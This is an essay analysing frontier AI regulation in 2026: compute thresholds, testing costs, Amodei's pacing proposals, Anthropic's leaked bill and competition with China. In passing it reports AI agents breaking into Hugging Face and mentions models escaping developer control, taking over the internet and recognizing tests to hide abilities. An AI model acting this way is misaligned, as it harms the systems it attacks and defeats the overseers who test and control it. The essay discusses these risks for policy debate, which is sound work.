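Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer can calculate a model's compute before training starts, when no one can yet test the model's abilities. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check the figure. The threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer that cuts its compute to stay below it will usually get a weaker model. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold only to decide which models deserve a closer look, and other evidence to decide what precautions the developer must take.

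Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast. Small models now regularly outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Hooker cites, for example, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which beat the older Falcon model with 180 billion. By the usual formula, Llama took about a fifth of the compute. Hooker also objected that governments had chosen their thresholds without explaining why danger should begin there.

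Hooker's examples are a serious problem for a threshold that stays fixed for years, but less so for one that a regulator updates, because the models in each pair came out at different times. Among models from the same year, the one with more compute is usually better, which is nearly enough for a first filter. Highly specialized models are harder to cover, because a threshold low enough to include AlphaFold would be useless for general-purpose models. Biological tools therefore need a separate rule, like the one in the 2023 order.

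The philosopher Toby Ord raised a newer difficulty in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Training thresholds are based on the assumption that a model's abilities are mostly settled when training ends. If users can make a model more capable by paying for longer thinking, a model below the threshold could do things regulators expected only from models above it. Developers can also use huge amounts of inference during training to generate practice attempts or synthetic text.

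The AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, and SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, but neither counts the compute that customers use after release. So far this compute has had a modest effect on general ability, but its effect on hacking could be much larger, because a program can check thousands of attempts automatically. A regulator would therefore have to test models, including those just under the threshold, with as much inference compute as a determined attacker could afford.

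Compute remains the best available early warning that a general-purpose model needs testing, but it is a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, by writers at LawAI, compares this difficulty to a familiar problem in AI development, where the goal a developer specifies differs from the one they intended. Legislators want to regulate dangerous models, but the rule they write covers models trained with more than a set number of FLOP.

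### What the alternatives miss

A threshold could rise with the size of the largest training runs. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run. It would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, few enough for a small agency to examine. However, a model could drop out of the rule without becoming any safer. If the largest run grew 5-fold a year, GPT-6 Astra would no longer be covered after 17 months, around February 2028, when attackers might still find its abilities very useful. A developer would also have to know the size of its rivals' largest runs, which they often keep secret.

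A regulator could instead review the threshold regularly. In comments on a draft California policy report, LawAI recommended that a capable body regularly update which models a policy covers. The Commission can already change the European threshold, and SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year from 2027. Regular review avoids automatic exemptions, but it works only if officials act faster than the trends they are following.

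Capability tests measure the danger much more directly, and a cheap model that can break into networks will fail them just as an expensive one would. But testing has to wait until the developer has trained the model, and by then its staff may already be using it. Testers can also miss an ability, especially if the model recognizes the test. A test for one danger reveals little about the others, so a model with great skill in biology and none in hacking would not be covered under the federal order. Under a voluntary system, agencies can test only the models that developers bring them.

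*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A company's spending on AI research and development could determine whether it is covered. The law would then apply to everything the company does, including its work on unreleased models, its security against theft and its use of AI to automate research. A developer couldn't avoid the law by splitting its work among several models that each stay just under a FLOP limit.

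Research spending is also a better trigger than revenue when a company trains a powerful model before it has anything to sell. SB 53's main duties wouldn't apply to a developer that spent $5 billion of investors' money on research and earned nothing, but a spending threshold would cover it from the start.

A spending rule can miss companies that imitate the leaders cheaply. If the threshold were $1 billion a year, it would cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which spent about $9 billion and $4 billion on research compute in 2025. Z.ai would fall below it, with total expenses of $312 million in the first half of that year. A year later Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which built working attacks on six versions of Firefox. Z.ai's spending has probably grown since then, but other small companies will be able to follow the leaders just as cheaply.

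A rule that combined research spending, compute and test results would leave fewer gaps. Spending could identify the companies that must open their internal work to inspection, a compute threshold could flag other developers' models for testing, and the test results could determine the precautions. SB 53 already combines compute with company size, and the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model that falls below its threshold. Neither law can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Asking for evidence about such a model is useful only before release, and may be impossible even then if the developer is outside the regulator's reach.

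## What testing and delay cost, and who objects

A frontier developer could probably pay for outside reviews, embedded evaluators, more safety staff and large-scale testing with 2–3% of what it spends on compute. Delay can cost more, because a company that holds back a model loses sales while its rivals may keep releasing theirs.

### A developer's safety bill

The table gives rough estimates for a developer that spends $40 billion a year on compute, which was Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026. The estimates assume that each specialist costs $1 million a year, including equity and overheads. For comparison, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) mentions Anthropic advertisements for entry-level jobs at around $400,000.

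| Item | Assumptions | Yearly cost | Share of compute bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reviews | Six models a year, four dangers each, four person-months per danger | $8 million | 0.02% |
| Embedded evaluators | 20 people | $20 million | 0.05% |
| Extra safety and security staff | 100 people | $100 million | 0.25% |
| Compute for testing | 2% of all compute | $800 million | 2% |

Barrett and colleagues needed the four person-months to review one argument about one danger. Anthropic recently moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026). The total depends mostly on the 2% for testing, which is a guess. Paperwork adds little, since a dozen people writing the reports that current laws require would cost $12 million. Security could add much more. AiSeek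 reports that Anthropic also wants to replace some of what it gets from outside suppliers, at a cost that depends on what it replaces.

Delaying a release could cost more than everything in the table. Suppose a rule kept Anthropic's new models off the market for 60 days and the company's revenue stopped growing during that time. At its third-quarter revenue and growth rate, Anthropic would lose about $1.6 billion in sales over the 60 days. Its revenue would then stay about 22% below what it would have been without the delay, for as long as the rapid growth lasted. This estimate is pessimistic for a rule that applies to every developer, since existing models would still attract some new customers. If only Anthropic had to wait, it could lose existing customers too.

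### Do bigger budgets make safety cheaper?

Costs that stay fixed become a smaller share of compute spending as that spending grows. The reviews, evaluators and staff in the table cost $128 million, or 0.3% of a $40 billion compute bill. In 2023, when Anthropic spent $433 million on compute, they would have cost 30% of that amount.

Testing costs more if regulators ask for more proof as the possible harm grows. In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $15 per hacking task. At that price, the three million failure-free trials needed to show a failure rate below one in a million would cost $45 million. If the possible harm grew tenfold, keeping the expected loss constant would take ten times as many trials and cost $450 million. The stricter Dutch rule would take a hundred times as many and cost $4.5 billion, more than a tenth of the compute bill. Running a model of a given ability gets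 cheaper every year, but regulators mostly need tests of the newest and most expensive models. The cost of a delayed release grows with revenue, so it doesn't shrink as a share of the budget either.

The fixed costs take up a much larger share of a smaller developer's budget. For Z.ai, the $128 million would have been about a fifth of its 2025 spending. A startup with a budget of $20 million a year would spend 40% of it on the outside reviews alone.

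David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, objects that Anthropic's proposals impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and don't work for the many small custom models that businesses build (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Sacks is right about any rule that covers every model. A compute threshold or a revenue test, like the one in California, removes most of the problem but leaves a gap for smaller models that people can download and alter, which have long worried safety advocates (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

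A government could narrow the gap by paying for some reviews itself. Reviewing one model for four dangers takes 16 person-months, or about $1.3 million, so 30 reviews a year would cost about $40 million.

### Amodei's three essays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for progressively stricter rules during 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed regulation like the FAA's. An outside body would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Until June, Anthropic had mostly backed disclosure laws. Amodei explained that rules written before the dangers were clear might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real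 risks.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress. The title echoes *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. He attributed his change of mind to AI speeding up AI research and to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

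The September plan was to put outside evaluators inside each company, coordinate among developers in democracies, and then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but that an extra year or two could be very useful with today's models.

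Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for a law in November, with five elements:

- Risk assessment. Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Outside testing. Government agencies, or organizations they license, test the models.
- Embedded evaluators. Outsiders with roughly the access of employees check whether a company's safety practices are adequate and work as described.
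- A speed limit on automated research. For perhaps 60–90 days at first, a developer may not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. An agency could lengthen the wait.
- Pacing. The government can hold back models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Other companies made similar appeals on the same day. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, under which developers would prove their safeguards before each new level. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

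The forecaster Eli Lifland broadly supports the first three elements. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research than adopt Amodei's version of pacing. Officials can count chips, but whether safety has kept up with capability is a contested judgment. Given the state of risk assessment, Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid such judgments at present. Lifland would still let the government block a model rather than trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

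### What a wait of 60 to 90 days gives up

If training compute grows 5-fold a year, it grows by a factor of about 1.3 in 60 days and 1.5 in 90 days. A developer that trained the model it had planned, but 60–90 days late, would fall behind the trend in compute by those factors. At the recent pace of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, that delay is equivalent to 2–3 points, about the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

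The real loss should be smaller, because a developer can change its plans during the wait. It can use newer chips and better methods, so the postponed training run can be larger and more efficient than originally planned.

Postponing a large final training run would free perhaps a twentieth of a developer's existing chips, which it could use to serve customers, run experiments or test safeguards. Anthropic should have no trouble using the freed chips, since it has been paying high prices for extra capacity at short notice.

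Amodei's speed limit is even milder in one respect. It restricts how a developer uses a new model in its own research, but customers could use the model in the meantime.

Delaying a release puts more financial pressure on a company than limiting its internal research. Anthropic's commitments for the year to September 2027 work out to about $12 billion every 60 days, or $17 billion every 90. Revenue from existing models can cover some of this, but Anthropic signed its contracts expecting revenue to keep growing, and much of that growth comes from new models. Companies therefore have more reason to resist long pre-release tests than limits on internal research, unless they expect that research to put them ahead of their rivals.

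### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has begun to try some of this voluntarily. In the November essay, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's parameters against theft and to improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the decision, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the wait could be longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research.

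Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated what these waits would do to the arrival of more dangerous systems:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, other research continues | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |

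A six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only about two to three days, or 5–7% of the postponement. This estimate assumes that research continues, so Anthropic's staff can keep improving the methods used in the later run. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. A wait before each new model helps with research works differently, because it interrupts, in every generation, the feedback in which one model speeds up work on the next. That is probably why the later milestone is delayed by more than a single wait. These estimates are medians from very wide distributions, and the 60–90-day estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

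Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a six-week delay could make Anthropic lose its lead over OpenAI while hardly changing the date when some company builds a dangerous system.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Others replied that moving staff to safety work was costly and that someone would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic's shares, listed less than two weeks earlier, rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026),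 which cites Reuters. The rise doesn't suggest that shareholders expect a short delay to cost the company much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

### Who would benefit from the rules

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. In September, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down whenever they liked, since they were the frontier. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks objected to the companies asking for antitrust relief, which he thought would let them form a cartel, and for an approval process that would replace product liability.

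Both of Sacks's alternatives have limits. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to one that doesn't, and companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. Liability works for ordinary harm, but no developer could pay for the worst disasters. Amodei wants both regulation and liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that obeying an AI safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. This addresses Sacks's fear that approval would replace liability, but not the complaint about fixed costs.

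Critics on the left also worry about capture but want more regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) rejects Trump's view that no regulation is needed but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf thinks that Amodei is sincere but that every proposal in the September essay happens to help Anthropic, partly because rivals would have to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has.

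Karpf's best argument is about who pays the embedded evaluators. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff at the next desk will eventually apply for jobs at the company, but they aren't independent if the company's investors pay them well. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron. Bank supervisors, by contrast, have government power behind them.

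This is an argument for changing how evaluators are paid, not for eliminating them. A 0.1% levy on a $40 billion compute bill would raise $40 million, enough for 100 evaluators at $400,000 each. A public body could choose and pay them. The November essay also partly answers Karpf by proposing a legal requirement and government-run or government-licensed testers.

### The leaked bill

Anthropic's draft law was weaker than the regulation its essays called for. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from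 a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

That would be very hard, because officials would have to prove that a disaster was imminent before anyone had used the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would have to consider how blocking a model might hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the bill doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

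The bill also let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the companies they checked, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim considers the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill from July, much stronger overall than Anthropic's draft, but finds the draft better on company security, escaped models and automated research.

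An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the June essay, which proposed that the government authorize and inspect private evaluators. Anthropic soon promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws. By the end of November, Amodei was asking for licensed evaluators, a well-defined administrative process for blocking models, and a federal law that would mostly leave states free to go further. These are real concessions to the critics, but a bill is better evidence than an essay of what a company will accept.

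Some critics object to Anthropic's whole strategy. On November 18, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web. Amodei defends the strategy by arguing that a leading company can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. The November essay admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz accepts that companies copy one another's practices but thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low to justify the extra speed.

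### China and the benefits of going faster

Amodei opposes a full pause mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland estimates that a waiting period would delay advanced AI by 3.5–5 months. If Chinese developers kept their pace, that delay would use up between 30% and 80% of the American lead. Chinese progress might slow too, since followers learn from the leaders' models.

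Amodei would protect the American lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, while seeking safety agreements with the Chinese government. Lifland thinks a lead of a few months is too short, because making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a deal with China. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. The two disagree most about how long alignment will take, and neither can point to a test that would settle the question.

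Delay also postpones whatever good AI will do. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI will eventually prevent a million deaths a year, a rule that delays it by two months would result in about 170,000 more deaths. To save as many lives on average, the rule would have to lower the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by about 1 in 50,000. That is a small reduction, but nobody has shown that a two-month wait would achieve it. The wait could reduce the risk only if the extra time went into making the models safer, such as by finding flaws or protecting them from theft.

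### Few companies, large sums

The concentration of capital makes rules easier to enforce, because an agency could cover most frontier training by watching only a handful of companies. Their largest data centers are hard to hide, since they use as much power as a city and need grid connections and permits. Lenders and cloud companies keep detailed records of who rents the chips, which would help officials check a limit on research compute. Agreement is also easier among so few companies. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12.

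The same concentration gives those companies much influence over the rules. Chip suppliers, cloud companies and lenders are counting on Anthropic's payments, so a long regulatory delay to its models would hurt them too. A company with that much at stake can afford to write model bills and lobby for them. In June, Amodei said Anthropic intended to give "substantial financial backing" to its proposals on testing and job losses. Smaller developers and the people a disaster would harm have no comparable budget.

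Despite its spending, the industry hasn't gotten the law that its leaders say they want. VandeHei and Allen wrote that eleven weeks after the September essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, only a voluntary accord that the companies signed at the White House. But blocking a bill is usually easier than passing one, so the better test of the companies' influence will come when Congress considers a rule they dislike.
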